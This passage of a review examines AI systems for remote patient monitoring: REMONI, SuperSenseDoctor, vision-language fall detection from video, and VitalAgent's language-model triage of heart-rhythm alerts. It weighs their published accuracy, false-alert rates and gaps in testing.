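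*Multitask Asynchronous Bidirectional Multimodal Agent for Personalized Treatment Companions* describes a system that relies much more on the model. Google's Gemini interprets video of the patient, and the system uses its interpretations both to issue alerts and to hold conversations. If Gemini misclassified a collapsed patient as asleep, the system might not issue an alert. The evaluation used only simulated data, so it can't show how often that would happen.

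REMONI's two paths, one for alerts and one for answers, still share a laptop, Wi-Fi connection and cloud servers, so a router failure stops both. Ho and colleagues describe no technical alarm for a watch that has stopped sending data. They also describe no acknowledgement from the caregiver and no backup if she doesn't respond. The alert in the telemetry case failed at this stage.

The language model's answers can also lead staff to dismiss a correct alert. A nurse might get a fall alert for a patient who has already had three false ones that day. If she asks REMONI what he is doing and the answer is that he is sitting on the floor and seems calm, she might go back to her other patients, although he has broken his hip. REMONI can retrieve the image itself, so a safer version might always show it next to the description. Another safeguard might be to require a call to the patient before anyone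 can close a fall alert.

Keeping the language model out of the alert path also has a drawback. A model with access to the patient's record might recognise and filter out some false alerts, but REMONI sends every alert from the fall network and the threshold rules straight to the staff.

### Staged falls and a day at home

Ho and colleagues trained and tested the fall network on FallAllD, a public set of recordings of staged falls. Fifteen volunteers wore motion sensors on the neck, wrist and waist while performing 35 types of fall and 44 everyday activities. They fell outdoors on grass instead of soft mats, and the falls included slips, trips, fainting and falls after which the person got up. Ho and colleagues used only the wrist recordings and reduced them from 238 measurements a second to 32.

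On the test recordings, the network had a recall (sensitivity) of 98% and a precision (positive predictive value) of 99%. Other models tested on the same collection had recalls of 87% to 93%, but their developers may have divided the recordings differently. Ho and colleagues don't say whether the same volunteers appear in both the training and the test data. If they do, the network may have learned how those fifteen people move and would probably do worse on new people.

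The network's precision was 99%, and it wrongly labelled about 1% of the non-falls as falls. Together these figures imply that falls made up roughly half of the test data. In a patient's home, months may pass without a fall, so the precision would be lower there.

Ho and colleagues don't report how long a window of movement the network judges, so this example assumes one window every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. If the network wrongly labels 1% of them as falls, it produces about 86 false alerts per patient each day. For a patient who falls once a month, that is about 2,600 false alerts for each real fall. To produce only one false alert every ten days, the network could mislabel no more than one window in 86,400 as a fall.

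The actual number could be much lower, since a patient spends hours asleep or in a chair, and stillness rarely resembles a fall. It could also be higher, because people at home do things that are not among the 44 listed activities, such as banging on a jammed drawer or throwing the watch onto a table. Measuring it would require long recordings from ordinary homes.

A fall lasts only a second or two, so designers can't filter out these alerts by waiting to see whether the signal persists, as they might with a fast pulse. They could require the wearer to lie still after the impact, but that rule would miss someone who struggles to get up and may need help just as badly.

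Staged falls may also be easier to detect than real ones, because volunteers know they are about to fall and let themselves go. A frail patient may clutch at a table or slide slowly off the bed without a hard impact, and a network trained on sharp impacts may miss her. The test recordings also came from the researchers' sensors, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how well the network works with the Samsung watch.

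### A patient who is always outside the range

The threshold rules have a different weakness, which shows up with patients whose readings are abnormal every day. A 70-year-old man with stable lung disease and treated high blood pressure might have an oxygen saturation of 91% and a blood pressure of 134/78 on an ordinary day, and his doctor would be content with both.

REMONI's limits are 95% for oxygen and 120/80 for blood pressure, so both readings would trigger an alert. If the system checked his oxygen every ten minutes and didn't merge repeated alerts, his oxygen readings alone would trigger 144 alerts a day. If a chest infection then lowered his oxygen to 84%, the staff would receive another low-oxygen alert, much like the hundreds they had already received that week. Ho and colleagues don't describe any severity levels that would distinguish this alert from the others.

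The same limits would also miss changes that matter for him. If he took his blood pressure tablets twice by mistake and his pressure fell to 95/62, he might faint on the way to the bathroom, but REMONI would not raise an alert because the reading is within its range.

Healthy people would set off alerts too. Many people's heart rates fall below 60 during sleep and exceed 100 when they climb stairs. MBZUAI had already recognized the danger of checking each vital sign separately, as REMONI's threshold rules do. *The AI will see you now*, an article about the university's earlier research on home monitoring, describes a man who was bored by a long film and whose vital signs might have prompted a needless 911 call if software had considered them one by one.

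Much of this can be fixed without a language model. The man's doctor could set his lower oxygen limit at 88%, and the software could require several low readings before raising an alert. A system that knew his usual level might do even better, and Kim and colleagues designed Sentinel to use this kind of context. But REMONI as published uses one set of ranges for everyone, so a clinic that used it unchanged would probably get most of its alerts from patients with long-term illnesses, who are also the most likely to need monitoring.

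### Activities and emotions from one frame

Ho and colleagues tested three vision models on about 500 short clips of ten people. For each clip, the models had to choose one of nine activity labels and one of five emotion labels. The best of the three, OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision, identified the activity correctly in 51% of clips and the emotion in 41%. LLaVA was right in 10% and 15%, no better than random guessing, and often answered that it couldn't identify anything. All three models date from 2023, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

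The design of the test also lowered the scores. GPT-4 Vision saw only the middle frame of each clip, and six of the nine activities form pairs that look alike in a single frame: sitting down and standing up, putting on and taking off glasses, and putting on and taking off a jacket. If the clips were evenly divided among the activities, a model that recognised every object and posture but had to guess the direction of movement would score about 67%. But more frames alone didn't solve the problem. Video-ChatGPT used about 100 frames per clip and identified the activity correctly in only 35% of clips.

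Scoring free descriptions is also difficult. In REMONI's test, "sitting" counted as wrong for a person who was sitting and drinking. In a follow-up, *Vision Language Models for Dynamic Human Activity Recognition in Healthcare Settings*, Abid, Ho and Karray (2025) tried four scoring methods on descriptions of older people's everyday activities. The newer GPT-4o scored from 13% to 100% depending on the method. The most generous method accepted a description of someone looking at a cup when the person was using a phone. The strictest rejected "washing a cup in the kitchen" because the reference description mentioned washing something in the kitchen sink. Abid and colleagues kept the two methods between these extremes, but a vision model's score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers decided what was correct.

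REMONI's clips are a poor test of how well it recognizes emergencies. The nine activities don't include falling or lying on the floor, and the emotion labels (angry, disgusted, happy, neutral and sad) don't include pain or confusion. GPT-4 Vision also tended to output "happy" or "neutral", which could falsely reassure a caregiver.

### What Ho and colleagues did not test

REMONI has no published results from real falls or real patients. Ho and colleagues didn't measure false alerts per day, and they didn't study how staff would respond to the alerts or whether the system would save them work. The paper's claim that REMONI could reduce workload is therefore untested, and given the figures above, the system could easily increase workload.

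The REMONI paper also doesn't report how often the language model turned a question into the right request, or how often its final answer was correct. It reports only how long the answers took. This is a large gap because REMONI's distinctive feature is its conversation with clinicians. A useful test would put several hundred questions to the system, including some about missing data, and count the answers that contain a hallucinated patient state.

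According to the paper, the system would soon go into real use and the team would fine-tune it with data from a clinic in Abu Dhabi. As of October 2026, the team doesn't appear to have published any results from the clinic. The closest public sign of this work is a news item from MBZUAI (2025) about an event at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, where Ho and his colleague Fakhri Karray discussed an agent system for remote patient monitoring. REMONI isn't named in it, and there are no patient numbers or results. The follow-up study by Abid and colleagues used a public video collection and no clinic data. The clinic work may still be under way, or the team may have moved on to a different system.

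### SuperSenseDoctor gives the model more control

*SuperSenseDoctor* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a newer prototype from Nanjing that uses Wi-Fi signals, radar and a heat sensor instead of a watch and a camera. It tracks an older person's breathing, heartbeat, movement and surface temperature at home without filming them or relying on them to remember to put on a watch.

A component that Zhang and colleagues call the Nurse Agent checks the data first. Despite its name, it uses fixed rules and contains no language model. Unlike REMONI's ranges, these rules account for the person's own baseline. They also raise an event when the radar and Wi-Fi readings disagree or the signal is poor, so unreliable readings are less likely to be mistaken for good health.

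High-risk combinations of signs then follow a "reflex path" that bypasses the language model. The model judges the remaining events and chooses a response, ranging from routine observation, to a message to the resident or a call to the family, to an emergency channel that requires human confirmation. Because it can choose routine observation, this model, unlike REMONI's, can stop a warning from reaching anyone. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which combinations follow the reflex path, so a fall without other warning signs may go to the model first.

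The parts were tested separately. The heart rate estimates differed from those of a Huawei watch by 2.0 beats per minute on average, and the breathing estimates differed from those of a chest belt by 0.2 breaths. These comparisons covered 2,686 one-second readings, or about 45 minutes. In the fall test, the system correctly classified 96.5% of replayed, labelled events, but this figure doesn't separate missed falls from false alerts. As with REMONI, there is no count of false alerts over days in a real home.

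Zhang and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios with hidden answers to test the language model, GPT-5.4. The model chose the expected level and type of response in 22. This is encouraging for a prototype, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real events, the result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 98%. The paper doesn't report whether the two mistakes were under-triage or over-triage.

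## Recognising falls and patient state from video

The best vision model in REMONI's image test identified the activity about half the time from a single frame of each clip. Newer models can process many frames at once, and since 2025 researchers have tested them on falls, which REMONI's test did not include. These models recognise a fall after it has happened, whereas Emory's bedside sensor alerts staff before the patient gets up.

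### How a model reads a clip

A camera may record 30 frames a second. Processing all of them with a language model would take a lot of computation, so software first selects a few. *Vision-language models for human motion understanding*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, describes the next steps. A vision encoder converts the selected frames into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and a connector puts the tokens into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The model receives them with a written instruction (the prompt) and generates a text answer.

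Designers can ask a model for a free description, a label from a fixed list or a score. Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, asked models to choose between A for a fall and B for no fall, and calculated a score from the probability of each letter. They repeated this with the letters swapped and averaged the two results, because a model may favour one letter whatever the video contains.

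Frame spacing determines whether a fall appears in the images the model receives. Ryu and Jung used eight frames per clip. In a 1.5-second clip, the frames are about 0.2 seconds apart, so a one-second fall appears in about five of them. In a five-second clip, they are about 0.67 seconds apart, and the same fall appears in one or two. If a designer spread the eight frames over a minute to save money, nearly nine in ten one-second falls would happen entirely between two frames. The frames would show a man standing beside his bed and then on the floor, much as they would if he had lain down on purpose.

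Even at that wide spacing, a patient who can't get up would appear in about 70 frames during ten minutes on the floor. The camera is therefore much more likely to capture him on the floor than during the fall, but the model still has to recognise that he needs help.

### Staged falls and real accidents

*OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) combines eight older collections of staged falls with 12,000 computer-generated clips and 818 internet videos of real accidents. Annotators labelled the videos frame by frame with 16 activities and postures. The labels distinguish a fall from "fallen", the state of someone still on the ground afterwards.

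Schneider and colleagues asked vision-language models to assign one label to each two-second, 16-frame clip, without first training the models on falls. The table shows the results on real accidents for three models with about eight billion parameters each, which is small by 2026 standards. Larger commercial models may do better.

| Model | Fall: sensitivity | Fall: specificity | Fallen: sensitivity | Fallen: specificity |
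|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 19.6% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 19.6% | 98.1% |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 26.7% | 98.7% |

A specificity of about 80% is low for an alarm. The scores imply that nearly a quarter of the test clips showed a fall, and even then only a little over half of the clips that InternVL labelled as falls actually showed one.

VideoMAE, a specialised video classifier about a hundredth of the size of Qwen and InternVL, detected falls roughly as well as they did. Schneider and colleagues trained it on staged and generated clips. Its F1 score for falls, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.6, compared with 67.8 for Qwen and 68.0 for InternVL. When trained only on generated clips, it was better than both at recognising people who had already fallen, scoring 42.3 against 29.2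 for Qwen and 31.0 for InternVL.

When trained on a single staged collection, VideoMAE did much worse on real accidents than on staged falls. After training on Le2i, which shows nine people in four settings, it detected every fall in that collection's test clips but only 57% of the accidental falls. After training on CaucaFall, its sensitivity was 100% on the staged test clips and 8% on the accidental falls. A detector trained on so few people and rooms may learn what the room looks like instead of how a falling person moves. Ryu and Jung found that a simple classifier could tell without error which of nine collections a clip came from, so the clips contain the information needed for this shortcut. The accident videos also have moving cameras, clutter and outdoor scenes that most staged collections lack.

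Qwen, which had no training on falls, changed in the opposite direction, recognising 9% of the staged falls in Le2i and 85% of the accidental falls. The Le2i test is small, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Differences between the two sets of falls probably explain much of it. Schneider and colleagues chose accident videos in which the fall was clearly visible, and they acknowledge that internet videos contain too many spectacular falls, such as those from heights or during sport. Laboratory volunteers fall more gently, which looks more like lying down.

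A frail patient who slides off a chair may look more like the volunteer than like someone falling off a roof, so 85% is probably too optimistic for monitoring at home. Ryu and Jung give the example of a clip in which a person gradually collapses beside a chair. An older version of Qwen gave the clip a fall score of 0.25, which rose to 0.33 after training on other collections. Both scores were below the 0.5 threshold, so the model missed the fall each time.

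### Fallen or lying down

InternVL and Qwen labelled at least 95% of the fallen people in one staged dataset as "lying", the label for someone who lay down on purpose. A system that treats lying as normal would raise no alert while the patient waited for help. Schneider and colleagues cite research that links long periods on the floor to higher mortality, so mislabelling a fallen person may matter more than missing the fall itself.

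The task partly explains the poor results, because a two-second clip of a man lying still in his kitchen doesn't show how he got there, and a human viewer would also have to guess from the surroundings. When Schneider and colleagues added definitions of the labels to Qwen's prompt, its sensitivity for fallen people rose from 14% to about 37%, while its specificity fell only from 98% to 97%. A longer description of the task raised sensitivity for falls from 85% to 95% but cut specificity from 76% to 56%. Changing a prompt's wording can therefore trade specificity for sensitivity, as lowering an alarm threshold does, but the effect is harder to predict.

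Ryu and Jung found the opposite error when they asked only whether a fall had occurred. More than two minutes after a fall, their trained vision-language models still reported a new one in 8% to 15% of clips. In one example, the person was still lying on the ground. The study counts such an alert as false, but it could help a patient whom nobody has reached yet. However, staff would get several alerts for one fall unless the software merged them.

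### False alerts over days of monitoring

Falls are rare even among hospital patients. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, linked 40 confirmed falls to 292,914 hourly records from one health system. That is about one fall in 305 days of monitoring, not counting any falls they couldn't link to the records. At this rate, a system with one false alert per patient-day would produce about 305 false alerts for every fall.

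Ryu and Jung's results show that a model can have a good average score and still be far from a usable alarm. They trained three vision-language models on eight of nine collections and tested them on the ninth, repeating this until each collection had been the test set. On average, the trained models ranked a random fall clip above a random clip without a fall 91% to 96% of the time. The figure was 95% for VideoMAE and 80% for a detector that tracks the positions of body joints.

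An alarm also needs a threshold, which Ryu and Jung set on a collection of outdoor security video so that each model wrongly flagged 1% of five-second clips. At that threshold, the trained models found 30%, 51% and 52% of the falls. A day contains 17,280 such clips, so the same error rate in continuous use would produce about 173 false alerts per patient per day before any alerts are merged. A quiet bedroom would probably produce fewer false alerts than these recordings. But Ryu and Jung chose the threshold using the same clips they tested it on, which makes the results look better than they would in practice.

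*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) measured false alerts in an occupied room. Junca and Junca founded Senecta, which paid for the work and develops the system they tested. The system monitors the room with a microphone and a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. When it detects a sudden sound with movement, or a large movement alone, it sends a short clip to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which decides whether somebody fell.

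Over 76 hours of ordinary life, the system sent Gemini 395 clips, and Gemini reported no falls. With so little recording time, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 false alerts a day. Junca and Junca excluded an afternoon when the team was testing the system and Gemini reported one fall. Including that afternoon would bring the total to one reported fall in 80 hours.

The low number of false alerts came with many missed falls. In the room, Gemini found four of the nine staged falls visible to the camera. With so few falls, the result is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 19% to 73%. In a public collection of laboratory clips, it found 69% of the falls by two volunteers whose clips the developers had not used to write the prompt. That figure excludes falls from bed, all of which it missed. Across all six volunteers, it missed 135 other falls and described 87 of them as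 deliberate movements, such as crouching or sitting down. The volunteers often got up within seconds, which made their falls look controlled.

By contrast, a classifier trained on the laboratory clips found all of the two volunteers' falls but produced 14 false alerts a day in the occupied room. A simple rule based on rapid drops in body height found 94% of the falls and produced 24 false alerts a day. Both of these conventional detectors would have looked better than Gemini on laboratory results alone, but few households would tolerate that many false alerts.

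Gemini also raised no alert for any of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor after a staged fall, including clips from a simulated wait of about 20 minutes. Gemini was asked only whether someone had collapsed. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether anyone is on the floor now and for how long. This question also avoids the need to distinguish "fallen" from "lying", which the models in OmniFall did badly.

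### When the camera cannot see the patient

A model can mislabel what the video shows, for example by reporting a fall when a patient crouches in plain view. It can also fail to abstain when the video doesn't show what the patient is doing, for example by reporting that he is resting when he is hidden behind the bed. A more accurate model would choose fewer wrong labels, but the system also needs a way to report that it cannot tell what a hidden patient is doing.

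*Logi-PAR* (2026), a paper on recognising patients' activities, warns that vision-language models produce plausible but false descriptions of what patients do. Nobody seems to have measured how often these models invent people, objects or emotions in patient-monitoring video. In REMONI's test, GPT-4 Vision tended to label faces "happy" or "neutral", but the test measured only wrong labels.

Research on other kinds of video is further along. According to *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), video models describe things that are absent from the footage, and most studies of whether models decline unanswerable questions have used still images. *TRAPSBench* (2026) instead uses videos of simulated physics. It found that models carry an internal signal that they should abstain but don't express it in their answers. Its scoring rule counts a hedged reply as an answer if the model still commits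 to a choice. The same rule would suit patient monitoring, because a nurse who reads "I'm not certain, but he seems to be asleep" is likely to act as though the patient is asleep.

The closest measurement for falls comes from Junca and Junca. In 15 clips from the occupied room, someone staged a fall but landed out of the camera's view. With an earlier version of the prompt, Gemini reported a fall in ten of these clips. When the researchers removed the sound, it reported only five, so it had apparently inferred the landing from the descent and the thud. These reports were correct, but with the same prompt Gemini also reported falls in both clips of someone deliberately lying down on the floor.

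The developers then added a sentence to the prompt stating that a person going out of view, including behind furniture, does not count as a fall. With this sentence, Gemini reported none of the 15 hidden falls and missed five of the nine visible ones, mostly because the person had landed at the edge of the picture. When Junca and Junca removed the sentence, Gemini found all nine visible falls and 13 of the hidden ones. For 16 of the 20 falls that Gemini missed with the sentence in place, its explanation described a person collapsing or losing balance.

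A sentence in the prompt had led the model to answer "no fall" when it could not see. Removing that sentence seems an improvement, but Junca and Junca tested the shorter prompt on only 73 clips of ordinary life, representing about 14 hours. It produced no false alerts, but the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about six a day.

Gemini also made a claim that the footage did not support. On the excluded afternoon, a person dropped behind the bed, stayed out of view for about ten seconds and came back on hands and knees. Gemini reported that someone "suddenly collapses onto the floor", although it also noted in the same answer that the person had ended up out of view. This may have been a staged fall, so the alert may have been right, but a caregiver reading the report would not know that the camera never showed the person reaching the floor.

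### Checks on the model's answer

Gemini's output form let it record that a person had gone out of view, but its final verdict had to be "fall" or "no fall". A third verdict, "cannot tell", could prompt the system to ask the patient whether she is all right. Gemini recorded "out of view" as the reason for 17 of its 20 misses in the room, so this option would have led to a check after most of them. It would also lead to unnecessary checks when people walked out of the frame. Junca and Junca similarly suggest that the model should report what is visible and ordinary software should decide how to respond.

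Many systems use a cheap detector as a trigger and send only suspicious clips to the language model. At the prices Junca and Junca paid, reviewing a whole day in 18-second clips would cost about $44 per patient, compared with about $2 for only the clips their trigger selected. The model can also reject the trigger's false alerts, but the system misses a fall if either stage misses it. If the trigger catches 90% of falls and the model confirms 80% of those, the system finds 72%. Junca and Junca's trigger produced a clip for 15 of 17 hidden falls, but they did not test it systematically, and a slow, quiet collapse in a busy room would not set it off.

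Sending the same clip twice may catch some falls that a single request misses. When Junca and Junca repeated the request, Gemini's answer changed on 4% of the laboratory clips, even at the setting meant to make its answers most consistent. Counting a fall if either answer reported one raised sensitivity from 67% to 72% across the six volunteers, with no false reports among 499 clips without a fall.

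Combining a camera with a wearable sensor could help because the two fail in different situations. *Fall Detection by Deep Learning-Based Bimodal Movement and Pose Sensing* explains that motion sensors often raise false alarms because they have no information about the surroundings, while cameras struggle in the dark or when blankets and furniture hide the person. *Real-Time Vision-Based Fall Detection Systems for the Elderly* points out that many older people also forget to put on wearable sensors.

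Suppose, for illustration, that the camera detects 85% of falls, the watch detects 90%, and their errors are unrelated. A system that requires both to agree would find about 77% of falls, and one that accepts either would find about 99%. Requiring agreement should remove many false alerts, such as those caused by a patient banging her watch on a table, but it would also block every alert while the watch is charging. A safer rule would require agreement only when both devices are working and the camera can see the patient. The nearest evidence comes from Junca and Junca's test, where removing sound had mixed effects. Of the nine visible falls, the number Gemini found fell from four to two with the newer prompt but rose from five to six with the older one.

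A person can also watch the clip before anyone sends help. When Gemini reported a fall in the laboratory clips, its timestamp was within a second of the landing in 99% of cases, so a reviewer could go straight to that moment. Ryu and Jung cite an observational study in memory care that linked real-time video notifications with shorter waits for assistance. To find missed falls, someone also has to check a sample of the clips in which the model reported no fall.

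These checks have to continue after installation, because a model can change when its provider updates it. Given the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 86% of the two volunteers' falls, version 3.7 found 80% and version 3.8 found 69%. A clinic that accepted each update automatically would have missed more falls. Retraining a model on local video may not improve it either. When Ryu and Jung retrained their InternVL model on five clips of falls and five other clips from a new site, its average ranking score decreased from 0.962 to 0.954.

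### What privacy measures cost in accuracy

A thermal camera shows a person's body and posture but not their face, so patients may accept one in a bedroom. The laboratory camera in Junca and Junca's test produced images of 32 by 24 pixels. Gemini's sensitivity for the two volunteers' falls dropped from 69% at that resolution to 48% at 16 by 12 pixels and 34% at 8 by 6 pixels, while false reports hardly increased. Gemini missed more falls in the coarser images partly because a blurred figure near the bottom edge looks like someone leaving the picture.

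A cheap sensor would probably produce worse results than these, because Junca and Junca made the coarse images by averaging pixels from a better one. Even the original images were too coarse to detect falls from bed, since a person on the bed and a person on the floor below it differed by only a few rows of pixels. Junca and Junca didn't compare thermal video with ordinary colour video of the same falls, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using heat instead of visible light.

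A depth camera measures the distance to each point in the room and can record the shape of a body without its colours. Junca and Junca report that researchers have run depth cameras in 13 apartments for years, but with conventional software. Junca and Junca's own thermal results are weak evidence of how well a vision-language model would interpret depth video.

Sound is harder to make private. The microphone in Junca and Junca's system helped Gemini recognise some hidden falls, but it also recorded conversations, and the clips went to Google's cloud service. Results from the video were also slow to arrive. Half of the requests from the room took more than 21 seconds, one in ten took more than 74 seconds, and for part of the study the service took minutes or returned nothing.

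Processing the video at home would keep it private and avoid some of these delays, but the model would have to be small enough to run on a computer there. In OmniFall, the two-billion-parameter version of InternVL recognised 77% of accidental falls, compared with 88% for the version four times its size. The smaller version recognised more of the people who had already fallen (36% against 20%), but the smallest Qwen model recognised only 5% of them. VideoMAE, which is much smaller than any of these, recognised falls about as well as the larger models, so a home system may not need a language model to detect them.

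Developers can also train a fall detector without filming patients. VideoMAE scored slightly higher on accidental falls after training only on generated clips (F1 score of 64.2) than after training on the eight staged collections (61.2). The detector would still need testing on real patients, because generated people may not fall the way frail people do.

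## VitalAgent, a language model that judges heart rhythm alerts

Monitoring programmes use ECG patches and watches to detect irregular heartbeats, which cameras cannot show. VitalAgent, a research system led from the University of Melbourne, adds a language model that judges how urgent a rhythm alert is. The model can make an alert more urgent but cannot cancel one, whereas REMONI kept its language model out of the alert path.

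In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly, and the heartbeat becomes irregular. The condition raises the risk of stroke, and roughly 32% of patients have no symptoms, as Oh, Rhee and colleagues (2026) note in *Cardiologent*.

As with a low oxygen reading, the urgency of an episode of abnormal rhythm depends on the patient. Oh and colleagues call the same episode a minor finding in a healthy 40-year-old but a reason to give blood thinners to an elderly woman with high blood pressure. A language model can take the patient's age and illnesses into account, but it may also report a rhythm that the ECG doesn't show. In one of their examples, an 80-year-old man's ECG showed extra beats from the lower chambers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, reported atrial fibrillation and based a treatment plan on it.

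### From ten seconds of ECG to an alert

VitalAgent cuts the ECG into ten-second windows and can check each one for fibrillation in two ways.

The first is ECGFounder, a neural network that analyses ECGs and contains no language model. Li, Aguirre and colleagues trained it on a database of hospital ECGs from about 1.8 million people, with labels for 150 rhythms and other findings (*An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, 2024). Doctors rarely write down everything an ECG shows, so the training reduced the penalty for confident predictions of findings missing from the labels.

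A hospital ECG usually records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, while a patch or watch uses only one. Li and colleagues therefore trained a smaller single-lead version. On recordings from a hand-held device, it scored a randomly chosen recording with fibrillation higher than a randomly chosen one without it 95.7% of the time. Most of the training data came from the United States, and the network has no access to a patient's medical history.

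The second check measures the intervals between heartbeats. VitalAgent labels a window as fibrillation if it meets three conditions:

- The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average, is above 0.06. With an average interval of 0.8 seconds, this means a standard deviation above 0.048 seconds.
- The entropy of the changes from one interval to the next, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is above 0.50 on a normalised scale.
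- The turning-point ratio, the share of intervals that are longer or shorter than both of their neighbours, is between 0.45 and 0.80. In a random sequence, it would be about two-thirds.

Ten seconds contain only about a dozen heartbeats, so a few extra beats can change all three numbers. Zhu and colleagues also set these limits using one recording from one patient, which is a narrow basis for rules that have to work for all patients.

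Before sending an alert, VitalAgent requires three positive windows in a row (30 seconds), each with an ECGFounder score of at least 0.9 for fibrillation or a related rhythm. When both checks are in use, either one can confirm a window. VitalAgent then sends an alert and opens a record for the event. While the record is open, it sends no further alert unless the urgency rises. The record closes after 20 seconds of readings without fibrillation.

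The language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, receives measurements such as the heart rate, the rhythm label and ECGFounder's scores, but not the ECG itself. It also gets summaries of clinical guidelines and a list of the patient's known conditions, which may be empty. It returns an urgency level from "none" to "critical", a reason and advice for the patient. VitalAgent calls the model only when something looks abnormal, such as an irregular rhythm or a heart rate outside 50 to 100, then reuses the answer until the evidence changes or 20 windows have passed.

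VitalAgent removes an event if the language model reports fibrillation that the other checks have not confirmed. This rule would block an invented rhythm like the one in the Gemini example. The model can't stop an alert that the other checks have confirmed.

The language model could still delay an alert indirectly. When it is switched on, a record closes only if the model's decision is also valid throughout the 20 seconds of recovery. If the model's service fails just after an episode, the old record could stay open and suppress the alert for the next episode.

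### Missed episodes and unmatched alerts

Zhu and colleagues tested four versions on 90.2 hours of public ECG recordings from 69 people. The recordings contained 47 annotated episodes, 40 of atrial fibrillation and seven of atrial flutter, a related rhythm that VitalAgent handles the same way. In the table, an episode is missed if no alert was sent during it, and an alert is unmatched if it doesn't correspond to any annotated episode.

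| Version | Episodes missed | Missed-alert rate | Unmatched alerts per hour | Unmatched alerts per patient-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate rule (heartbeat intervals only) | 23 of 47 | 48.9% | 4.11 | 99 |
| ECGFounder | 35 of 47 | 74.5% | 0.21 | 5 |
| ECGFounder and interval rules | 35 of 47 | 74.5% | 3.39 | 81 |
| ECGFounder, interval rules and language model | 32 of 47 | 68.1% | 3.87 | 93 |

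None of these versions is close to a usable alarm. Even at ECGFounder's five unmatched alerts per patient-day, a nurse monitoring 200 patients would receive about 1,000 a day. Adding the interval rules to ECGFounder multiplied the unmatched alerts by 16 without reducing missed episodes.

The daily figures are extrapolated from only 70 to 83 minutes of ECG per person. They also leave out alerts during stretches of ECG that had no rhythm label. There were 41 such alerts with ECGFounder and the interval rules, and 53 when the language model was added, so both versions may produce more false alerts than the table shows.

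ECGFounder's low rate needs another test. Zhu and colleagues chose its alert settings on separate recordings and then checked them on 5.5 hours of new data. The settings failed the standard they had set in advance, because they produced three unmatched alerts and an older method produced one. Zhu and colleagues disclose the failure but used the settings anyway.

Rhythm alerts that go directly to patients can also create work for clinics. *From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable ECG research, reports that more than half of the people who received an irregular pulse notification in the Apple Heart Study contacted a healthcare provider. It also cites research linking false fibrillation alerts from smartwatches to lower perceived physical well-being.

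### Why an accurate detector produced so few alerts

ECGFounder correctly classified 99.8% of the windows that contained fibrillation or flutter, and it found at least one positive window in every episode. Yet only 12 of the 47 episodes produced an alert. The system dropped the other 35 in the steps between classifying a window and sending an alert.

Fourteen episodes never had three confirmed windows in a row. Eleven of these lasted less than 30 seconds, so VitalAgent could not have confirmed them however well ECGFounder performed. Doctors conventionally require about 30 seconds of fibrillation on an ECG to diagnose it, so these misses may not matter much. ECGFounder confirmed all but three of the 36 longer episodes.

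The remaining 21 episodes were confirmed but produced no new alert because an earlier record was still open. Some of these missing alerts may be harmless. If a patient's heart switches from fibrillation to flutter, the annotations count a new episode, but the caregiver has already received an alert about the ongoing abnormal rhythm. However, a false alert may also have opened the record. If a nurse checks a patient at 9:00, finds a normal pulse and dismisses the alert, she may get no new alert when real fibrillation starts at 9:20.

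The published breakdown doesn't separate these two cases, so the 74.5% missed-alert rate is hard to interpret and probably overstates how often a caregiver would be unaware of the problem. A more useful measure would count the patients whose fibrillation nobody was told about and record how long it lasted. The system could also send a reminder if an abnormal rhythm continues, or let the nurse close a record herself after checking the patient.

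The confirmation and suppression rules can't simply be removed, because ECGFounder also labelled 13.4% of the windows without fibrillation as positive. At that rate, a patient with a normal rhythm all day would have about 1,160 false positives in 8,640 windows. The 0.9 threshold, the 30-second wait and the suppression of repeat alerts together reduce these to about five unmatched alerts.

The same rules may explain why the heart-rate rule missed fewer episodes, although it recognised only 78.8% of the fibrillation windows. A detector that repeatedly stops detecting an abnormal rhythm closes its record and can then send a new alert when it detects the rhythm again. The heart-rate rule also sent an unmatched alert about every 15 minutes, and alerts that frequent will coincide with some episodes by chance. Its lower missed-alert rate is therefore weak evidence that it is the better detector.

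### What the language model added

With the language model, the number of episodes with an alert rose from 12 to 15, although the detections, confirmations and new alerts were identical. The three extra episodes counted because the model raised the urgency of a record that was already open, which sent another alert during the episode.

These extra alerts could still be useful, for instance if a nurse had ignored the first one. But the model also added about 0.48 unmatched alerts an hour, or roughly 40 over the whole test, which is more than a dozen for each extra episode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the language model brought no clear net benefit.

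The language model also did not speed up the first alert in the latest test. Twelve episodes produced an alert both with and without the model, and in each the first alert came at the same time either way. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler detector, the model cut the median delay from 220 to 105 seconds.

The design made extra alerts likely. The detectors always rate fibrillation as "low" urgency, and under its prompt the language model should prefer "medium" unless the evidence warrants escalation. A model that follows this instruction will upgrade a routine episode and send a second alert. The prompt also includes a warning about alert fatigue and an instruction to choose the lowest level that the guidelines support, but the model can't reduce the number of alerts even if it judges most of them unnecessary. Changing the default to "low" might prevent many of these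 upgrades.

The model may also have had too little information to judge the alerts. If a patient's list of known conditions is empty, the model can't distinguish the healthy 40-year-old from the elderly woman with high blood pressure. A fairer test would supply medical histories and ask cardiologists to rate the urgency of each episode. Zhu and colleagues tested only one language model. No patients or staff took part, so it is unclear whether anyone would respond differently to an alert marked "medium".

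### Letting software cancel alerts

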